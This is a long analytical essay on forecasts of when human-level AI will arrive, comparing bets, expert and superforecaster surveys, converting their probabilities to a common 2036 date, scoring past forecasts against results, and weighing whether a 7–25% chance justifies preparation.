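Even Brundage's 91% is less reliable than it looks. Both men promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400. The break-even point is still 91%, but the effective stakes are now small enough for side benefits to outweigh them. If he thinks the publicity is worth $1,000, he should accept at any probability above 68%. On the same assumptions, Marcus would come out ahead even if he were sure to lose, so we couldn't infer any limit on his beliefs from the bet. The two say they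 wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, so publicity was a significant consideration.

Only Brundage's limit carries over to later years. If he gave a probability of at least 91% by the end of 2027, he must give at least as high a probability to the same tasks by 2036. Marcus's upper limit of 91% applies only up to 2027, so he could have considered AI certain to do all ten tasks by 2030.

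### What Marcus has offered and said since

In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet Musk $500,000 that his forecast of AGI by 2029 was wrong (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). In 2024, Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Musk had not replied when Marcus described the offer in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*.

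If the stakes were equal, the 2022 offer implies Marcus gave AGI by 2029 less than a 50% chance. His figure was probably much lower, since few people would risk half a million dollars on a coin toss, but we can't infer from the offer whether it was 2% or 30%. The 2024 offer concerned a harder event and a deadline less than two years away, so we can infer even less from it about the 2030s.

OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results on 6 October. The next day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of automatic proof checking with no generality at all. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods for anyone to tell.

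Marcus was more definite after the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. If it had, he argues, Alpöge wouldn't have had to guide the work for months. The work also depended on Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little else.

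Marcus makes a good argument that mathematical success may not spread to other fields, but the only probability we can infer from his essay is zero for AGI by November 2026. He could have written the same essay whether he thought the chance of AGI by 2036 was 1% or 25%.

### Critics who offer no early chance

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask when human-level AI will arrive. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity. Companies and public bodies take decades to reorganize around such a technology, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no single level of ability would bring sudden economic or social effects.

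These critics estimated that the *adoption* of AI will take "decades". Their estimate doesn't give us a probability, low or otherwise, that human-level AI will exist by 2036.

In a 2021 paper, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explained why confident predictions of when human-level AI will arrive so often turn out wrong. She argued that researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence, and that they misjudge which abilities are hard. Things people do without effort, like making sense of a busy street, have proved harder for machines than chess. Researchers also describe programs with words like "understand", which misleads the researchers themselves.

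All of this is a reason to distrust anyone's early date, and nearly as good a reason to distrust a confident late one, because someone who doesn't know what the missing pieces are can't know how long they will take to find. Mitchell doesn't object to other people recording their forecasts. When Marcus first offered to bet Musk in 2022, she suggested that they use Long Bets, a site for public wagers, as Marcus mentions in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*.

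Other critics argue only against a particular early date. One cognitive scientist finds the case for AGI within three to five years unconvincing. He or she points out that developers train models on material that overlaps with the tests, and that scores often fall when someone changes the questions. Psychologists check whether a test of human intelligence predicts performance at anything else, but hardly anyone has done this for AI benchmarks. The growth rates behind the early forecasts may also slow together, since investors would spend less on computing power if the software stopped improving. These are serious objections to a forecast of 2030, but a reader who accepted them all could still reasonably put a 20% probability on AGI by 2036.

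The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, gives dates. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. He wrote that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. A robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does would not come in his lifetime, by which he meant not before 2050. His reasons came largely from his work building robots. He thinks people who see a machine perform impressively assume it has much broader competence than it does, and that people underestimate how long it takes to make anything work reliably outside a laboratory.

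In 2018, Brooks predicted that a robot able to match a dog would arrive "no earlier than 2048", which amounts to a probability near zero for every year before that. A machine that could do every task better than people (HLMI) could presumably match a dog, so his forecast also implies a probability near zero for HLMI by 2036. He might give a higher probability to AI that does only desk work, which doesn't need a robot.

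Brooks and Erdil are unusual among critics in having given dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them. Any collection of skeptics' probabilities therefore comes from the minority who are comfortable giving one, which includes Erdil and Karpathy but not Narayanan, Kapoor or Mitchell. If the critics who decline to answer would have given lower figures, the collection makes skeptics look more open to an early date than they are, and nobody can correct for this without asking them.

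## Putting the figures on one date

Erdil gives a 30% chance of human-level AI by April 2035, the LEAP experts 20% by 2039 and the AI researchers 10% by next year. To compare these forecasts, we can convert each into the chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2036, given that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026.

Putting the figures on one date means removing the probability that forecasters put on years that have now passed, and estimating their forecasts for 2026 and 2036 from the forecasts they gave for other years.

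### Removing the years that have passed

Take the probability that the forecaster put on the years 2027 to 2036, and divide it by all the probability they had left for after 2026, including the chance that the event never happens. If F(*t*) is the probability of arrival by the end of year *t*, then

chance by 2036, given no arrival by 2026 = (F(2036) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026))

This matters more for older forecasts. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports median answers of a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A curve through the first two points reaches about 21% at the end of 2026 and 43% at the end of 2036. Quoting 43% as these experts' chance for 2036 would include the 21% they gave to dates that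 have already passed. The formula removes it and gives (0.43 − 0.21) / 0.79, or about 28%.

The formula adjusts only for the fact that the event hasn't happened. Someone who answered in 2013 has since seen much other evidence about AI, and might now give a figure quite different from 28%.

### Estimating the years in between

Hardly anyone gives a probability for exactly 2026 or 2036, so we have to interpolate. The simplest assumption is that AI which hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving in each year between two known points. The probability that it has *not* arrived then shrinks by the same fraction every year. For known years *a* and *b*, that yearly fraction is

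*q* = ((1 − F(*b*)) / (1 − F(*a*)))^(1/(*b* − *a*))

and the yearly chance of arrival is 1 − *q*.

**AI researchers, 2023.** The averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The probability of no arrival therefore falls from 90% to 50% in twenty years, and *q* is (0.5/0.9)^(1/20) = 0.971, a yearly chance of 2.9%. Going back one year from 2027 at this rate gives F(2026) = 7.3%, and going forward nine years gives F(2036) = 30.9%. The converted figure is

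(0.309 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) = 25%

We can check the interpolation here, because Adamczewski reports that the published curve reaches 20% in 2031. The constant rate also gives 20% for 2031.

**Superforecasters, 2022.** Their medians for Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists were 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The probability of no arrival falls from 99% to 79.5% in twenty years, a yearly chance of 1.1%, which gives F(2036) = 7.3%. About half of the 1% belongs to the years up to the end of 2026, so F(2026) = 0.5%, and the converted figure is

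(0.073 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) = 7%

**LEAP experts, 2026.** Their two answers about AGI multiply to a chance of about 20% by 2039. They answered in April and May 2026, so we can treat F(2026) as zero. The probability of no arrival then falls from 100% to 80% in thirteen years, a yearly chance of 1.7%. Over ten years this comes to

1 − 0.8^(10/13) = 16%

Spreading some of the probability over the rest of 2026 would lower the result to 15%.

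Erdil is the only critic whose figures convert this well. His 30% by April 2035 and median of about 2045 imply a yearly chance of about 3.5%, which gives 30% by 2036. His revenue argument makes arrival in 2025 or 2026 unlikely, and if he gave those years no chance, the figure rises to 34%. Brooks gave a near-zero probability to a robot that matches a dog before 2048, so his figure for 2036 is also near zero.

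| Source | Date asked | Event | Original figure | Chance by end of 2036, if not by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 25% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people (FAOL) | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 7% |
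| Superforecasters (Hadshar) | October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 | 7% |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that affordable AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 | 16% |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | 30% by April 2035, 50% by about 2045 | 30% |

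AI Impacts' December 2024 survey ought to replace the 2023 one here. But the mathematics date that Todd reports from it is a single median for a much narrower event, so we can't convert it. Anyone with that survey's 10% and 50% years for HLMI can use a shortcut. If the two years are *N* years apart, and the 10% year is close to the present or already past, the ten-year chance is about

1 − (5/9)^(10/*N*)

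For the 2023 survey, *N* is 20 and the answer is 25%.

Under the same conversion, the researchers surveyed in 2023 are clearly more optimistic about an early arrival of HLMI than those surveyed in 2016 and 2022, whose forecasts convert to 15% and 16%. The 10% years alone suggest a different order. Grace and colleagues list them as 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 2016 researchers therefore seem the most open to an early arrival on that measure, but their converted figure is low because their 50% year was 2061.

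### How much the method matters

A constant rate is convenient, but many people expect AI to become more likely to arrive each year as researchers solve more of the problem. A Weibull curve allows for this:

F(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*c* × *t*^*k*)

Here *t* is the number of years since the forecast. Two known points determine *c* and *k*. The yearly chance is constant when *k* is 1 and rises when *k* is above 1.

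For the AI researchers' HLMI forecast, *k* is close to 1 and the answer stays at 25%. For the LEAP experts, the points for 2039 and 2050 give a *k* of about 1.4, and the answer drops slightly, from 16% to 14%. For the superforecasters of 2022, *k* is about 2.5 and the answer drops from 7% to 4%. Under the constant-rate method, their yearly chance jumps about ninefold at the end of 2030, from roughly 0.1% to 1.1%, only because the tournament asked about that year. Nobody is likely to have believed that, so 4% is probably the better estimate, though we can't tell from the tournament's questions which is right.

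The superforecasters' other answers give a similar range. They gave the four-part "advanced AI" system a 5% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060, which converts to about 6%. They gave cheap AI that can fully replace human labor a 13% chance by 2070, which converts to about 3%, or less if the rate rises over time.

For the AI researchers, the wording of the question affects the figure far more than the shape of the curve does. Replacing HLMI with full automation of labor (FAOL) cuts the figure from 25% to 7%, and using a Weibull curve leaves that 7% unchanged. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also has a large effect. According to Grace and colleagues, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away under the fixed-years framing and 17 years away under the fixed-probabilities framing. The median answers that Adamczewski gives for each framing convert to a 14% chance under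 fixed years and a 30% chance under fixed probabilities. Adamczewski's preferred summary, which pools HLMI with FAOL and uses the median, reaches 20% in 2048 and converts to roughly 9%.

The result also depends on whether we remove the expired years before or after averaging the forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gave 50% by 2026 and 90% by 2036, and another gave 0% and 10%. Their averages are 25% and 50%, which convert to 33%. Converting each forecast separately gives 80% and 10%, which average 45%. Converting the average gives less weight to the forecaster who expected an early arrival and has so far been wrong, which seems reasonable if we treat the two as rival theories. The 25% for HLMI comes from converting an average, but the order probably matters less there than in this example because the averaged curve put only about 7% on the years up to 2026.

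### Why the rows shouldn't be averaged

The five rows in the table share a date but describe different events, from Bostrom's opinion to the automation of every job, so their mean of 17% is not the probability of any one event. HLMI is a harder standard than the LEAP panel's, so a consistent person should give it a lower probability, but in the table its probability is higher, 25% against 16%. Averaging the two would hide this conflict.

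The figures are also a mix of means, medians, a product of two medians and one man's opinion. Only the HLMI figure assumes that nothing disrupts science. The superforecasters answered three and a half years before the LEAP experts.

An average would also depend on which rows it includes. The mean falls to about 14% without Erdil and rises to 19.5% without FAOL. Averaging would not remove errors that several sources share. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and adding a second survey with the same bias would make the result look more reliable without reducing that bias.

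It is more useful to pick the row whose event matters for the reader's decision. Someone planning for the automation of office work should start with the LEAP experts or Erdil, and someone planning for robot electricians should look at HLMI and FAOL together.

### If the event has already happened

The conversion fails for anyone who is sure that human-level AI already exists, such as the philosophers and scientists who argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here. For them F(2026) is 100%, so F(2036) is too, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The ten-year chance is conditional on human-level AI not existing yet, which they consider false. Their forecast contains no information about that case, so it implies neither 0% nor 100%. To include them, we would have to ask about a harder event that they agree hasn't happened, such as HLMI.

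Someone who is merely unsure whether today's systems count can still use the formula. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that "AGI" means a low bar, which AI has already met, or a high one, which AI has a 10% chance of meeting by 2036. Then F(2026) is 50% and F(2036) is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and the formula gives

(0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 10%

This is the same as the forecast for the high bar. Supposing that AGI hasn't arrived rules out the low bar, so the converted figure is for a harder event than the original.

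Questions about when a person or group will judge that AGI has arrived mostly avoid this problem. A LEAP panelist who thinks AGI arrived last year can still estimate when more than half of the panel will agree, because asking the panel would show whether it agrees yet.

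## Checking the figures against what has happened

Forecasts of human-level AI for 2036 can't be scored yet, but the same groups also forecast test scores, competition results and revenue, and many of those results are now known. Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters underestimated it the most. How much this should raise their probabilities of human-level AI for 2036 depends on how closely test scores are related to human-level AI.

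### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had assigned to the results AI reached.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
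| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One outcome with a 10% forecast proves little, since such outcomes should happen a tenth of the time. Four unlikely outcomes together are harder to attribute to chance. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. The results weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once, but the chance of all four can't exceed the smallest figure, 2.3%. For the domain experts, the chance is about one in 500 if the results were independent, and at most 8.6% if they weren't.

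The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

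Expecting little change usually works well in forecasting. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. AI test scores moved quickly, so expecting little change probably made superforecasters' AI forecasts too low. It may also have lowered their probability of AGI by 2030, which was 1%.

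### LEAP forecasts and outcomes

LEAP's panelists answered about three years later, when ChatGPT and its successors were already available, and still underestimated progress. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. He had expected faster progress than most panelists on the first two tests in this table.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
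|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
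| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd says his forecasts were low because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he had guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also says he hadn't appreciated how scores rise when progress is steady. If a model's odds of solving a problem double at each step, its score goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. The early gains look trivial, so a forecast that extends them in a straight line will be far too low a year later.

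The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human time, that a model completes with a given reliability. When LEAP asked its panelists about the 80% horizon on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. They expected it to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, and Anthropic's Mythos model came close to that before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the median forecast for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on this question.

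METR's newest headline figure can't settle those forecasts because it uses 50% reliability, which is an easier standard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

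### Decades early in mathematics

Measured in years, the forecast that missed by the most was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis in November. Williams reports that the Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

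The median of 2054 was 28 years off, but if the yearly chance is constant, it still implies about a 4.5% chance of the event by the end of 2026. On that assumption, the miss is bad but comparable to the superforecasters' misses on MATH and MMLU.

The people who expected fast progress did not foresee this result either. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, yet he later gave only a 7% chance of a result like this by December 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a famous problem by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure.

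### What the critics got right and wrong

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the mathematics, in July 2025. Todd points out that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus did better against Musk, who had forecast AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That forecast failed, and Marcus would have won the million-dollar bet he had offered Musk, who didn't reply. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) notes that Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another million-dollar bet, and Musk again didn't reply.

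In the same essay, from 2 September, Marcus judged that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. After the autumn results, that count looks out of date for at least two tasks: turning proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. The judges could still object that a mathematician guided the Riemann work, or that a mathematical proof isn't a scientific discovery. Brundage needs eight tasks to win, and no one has shown that AI is closer to writing Pulitzer-caliber books than it was in August.

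Critics who doubted that success on checkable tasks would carry over to tasks that require judgment have better evidence. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor, one of the two computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, was not surprised.

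AI has also had little visible effect on output or jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Todd, who took AGI by 2030 seriously, predicted the same thing, so the outcome doesn't favor either side.

### Forecasts that were too bold

Like Musk's 2025 date, a forecast in *AI 2027* was too early. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Another pointed out that a graph in *AI 2027* put the horizon at four hours by the end of that year. The record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

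The scenario was also too fast on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Its forecast was 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best system scored about 75%. According to Epoch AI, the score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Epoch AI had surveyed 421 forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, and their median forecast for the test was 88%.

But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, which Todd considers one of the better forecasting records. He also found AI company leaders a little too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

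OpenAI said in the autumn of 2025 that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it met that goal by its own measurements, with a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports company data from two months later in which OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. That completion rate on research tasks would be disappointing for a human intern, although the system works very fast.

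The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has since concluded that its forecasts were too slow. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then moved their forecasts much earlier, and now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. That is a large revision to base on one estimate, particularly since METR would not have been surprised by any true speed-up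 between 1.3-fold and threefold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How far the misses should move a forecast

When forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong, they were mostly too low. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected HLMI after 2030 also forecast lower test scores than those who expected it sooner. If the low forecasts and the late dates come from the same beliefs about AI, the forecast errors are also evidence against the late dates, and so a reason to raise the early probabilities.

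An invented superforecaster shows how large the correction could be. In 2022 she gives a 10% chance to a fast world, in which language models keep improving quickly, and 90% to a slow one. She thinks test results like those AI later reached have a 60% chance in the fast world and 4% in the slow one. Overall that makes

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4% = 9.6%

which is close to the real superforecasters' average. Once she sees the results, her chance of being in the fast world should rise from 10% to 0.06 / 0.096, or about 63%.

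This may or may not change her forecast of human-level AI. If she gives it a 20% chance within ten years in the fast world and 1% in the slow one, her overall figure rises from about 3% to about 13%. If she gives it 3% in both worlds, because she thinks test scores have little to do with human-level AI, her figure stays at 3%. Most of the disagreement about the XPT's misses is over which of these two sets of estimates she should hold.

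Erdil's view is close to the 3%-in-both case, and he held it before the autumn results. Someone who forecast low scores and decided that tests don't matter only after being wrong has a weaker excuse. The superforecasters who gave the MMLU result a 7.2% chance were wrong about the test itself.

Still, there are good reasons to think the tests overstate AI's abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. The tasks are mostly in software, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. The human times also come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who already knows the project. AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

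The horizon is hard to interpret even as a measure of software ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

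*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam puts the 80% horizons at roughly 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes on Google's, while the horizons for the same models on the METR scale were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam reconstructed the METR figures from a general index of AI ability. Success at work is also a flawed measure, because researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which can hold the success rate down while ability rises. But that alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

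In the XPT, participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions didn't hold consistently different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. This is a further reason to ignore the short-run scores, but only a partial one, because the comparison concerned risks, not dates for AGI, and most of the questions used to score accuracy had nothing to do with AI. In Epoch AI's survey, which did ask about AI, people who expected HLMI later scored about as well as the others or slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine-tenths of that group still expected HLMI by 2040, so it included few people whose dates were as late as those skeptics typically give.

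Economic forecasts have had mixed results. Most people were right that output and employment would barely move, but even Epoch AI's enthusiasts underestimated AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 by nearly half. They forecast $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The revenue error should matter most to Erdil, whose dates depend on how fast AI revenue can grow toward the $20 trillion a year he gives for all remote work. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year, or 0.5% of that. The slowdown Erdil expects hasn't appeared yet, and at 2025's rate of 4.8-fold a year, the remaining 200-fold growth would take about three and a half years. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take nearly eight.

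### Figures older than the autumn results

Every row in the table of converted figures predates the autumn of 2026. The newest figures, the AGI dates LEAP experts gave in the spring, came before the Navier–Stokes result, the Riemann proof and METR's November reports. Karpathy's "decade", LeCun's remarks about timing and the probabilities for LEAP's rapid scenario also predate these events. Marcus has written since the Riemann proof but gave no number.

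Older figures need more correction. The LEAP experts already knew about the Olympiad gold and the jump in test scores when they answered, so raising their 16% because of the XPT's misses would count the same evidence twice. Only events after May are new evidence for them. The superforecasters' 7% dates from 2022, before any of these developments, and the best correction is to replace it with superforecasters' current estimate.

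The first direct test of a figure in that table comes in 2030, when the XPT's question about Bostrom and AGI resolves. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group was right.

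## Judging what the figures concede

Some people argue that we can decide what to do without knowing whose forecast is right. If even skeptics give human-level AI a real chance of arriving within ten years, that chance may be reason enough to prepare, whatever date they think most likely.

### The argument in three steps

1. People who doubt that human-level AI is close still give it a probability of at least *p* within ten years.
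2. An event of that size deserves preparation at a probability of *p*.
3. So it deserves preparation even if the doubters are right that it is probably decades away.

The converted figures support the first premise, with a *p* of roughly 7% to 25% depending on the group and the event, but not the second, which is about costs and benefits. Although the conclusion makes the median irrelevant, *p* still matters because preparing might be worthwhile at 20% but not at 3%.

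### From a 10% chance to "long" timelines

Ten years ago, the first premise was the hard one to establish. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained why Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he ran, took AI seriously. He gave "transformative AI" at least a 10% chance within twenty years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more.

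He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could do most of the world's paid work at about human cost would probably qualify. The bar is lower than the one for human-level AI, because a system that developed a revolutionary technology without human scientists would probably also qualify, even if it lacked many other human abilities.

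Karnofsky gave surveys little weight because he thought respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers who were his friends, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the human abilities that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list was not clearly long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error, so the 10% was not a concession from skeptics.

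Karnofsky gave a probability of at least 10% for the twenty years ending in 2036. If the yearly chance is constant and nothing happens in the first ten years, that 10% implies about 5% for the last ten. The superforecasters of 2022 were among the most doubtful groups, but their forecast converts to 7%, slightly above that 5%.

Karnofsky later collected other people's estimates on his blog, Cold Takes. *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* lists about 20% by 2036 from a survey of experts and more than 10% from Cotra's model. He also warns that slightly different survey questions produced much later dates.

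In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025), Helen Toner recalls that people with "short" timelines used to say that advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, so it was time to prepare. Their opponents saw no sign of it coming within thirty and thought preparing would waste time. By April 2025, many people with "long" timelines were saying ten or twenty years themselves. Toner wants governments to build technical expertise, and she wants more work on measuring AI systems and understanding how they work inside.

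This is a good argument against some skeptics. Anyone who opposed preparation only because human-level AI was more than thirty years away, and who now thinks it is fifteen years away, no longer has a reason to oppose it. But the argument doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that reaching AGI would be a decisive event whenever it happened.

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident of an early or a late date, because well-informed people disagree too much and most are unsure themselves. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He compares a government that plans only for its preferred date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

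The volcano comparison makes the argument look easier than it is, because everyone agrees that an eruption would be harmful and that evacuation plans work, leaving only the probability to discuss. With AI, people also disagree about the harm and about what would prevent it.

Ord wants people to prepare for AI arriving late too. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so writing one keeps 80% of its expected value. A commenter in the Forethought essay's forum discussion gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, which would cut the book's expected value by half. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

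### An eight-year program at four probabilities

Suppose a government can start a program at the beginning of 2027 to train inspectors, build a laboratory for testing AI and write emergency plans. The program costs $100 million and takes eight years. If human-level AI arrives between 2035 and 2044, the program prevents $1 billion of damage on average. If AI arrives sooner, the program isn't ready, and after 2044 it is out of date.

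With a constant yearly chance, the probability that AI hasn't arrived after eight years is (1 − *p*)^0.8. The probability that it then arrives in the following ten years is *p* again. So the chance that the program is useful is

*p* × (1 − *p*)^0.8

Three of the probabilities in the table are the converted figures for the 2022 superforecasters, the LEAP experts and the AI researchers asked about HLMI. The fourth, 2%, represents someone more doubtful. The probabilities are for different events, but here we can treat them as four opinions about the same one.

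| Chance within ten years (*p*) | AI arrives too early | Program is useful | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | $20 million | −$80 million |
| 7% | 5.6% | 6.6% | $66 million | −$34 million |
| 16% | 13.0% | 13.9% | $139 million | +$39 million |
| 25% | 20.6% | 19.9% | $199 million | +$99 million |

The answer changes at a *p* of about 11%. It changes back at about 94%, because at that level AI will almost certainly arrive before the program is ready. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about real policy when they say that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right.

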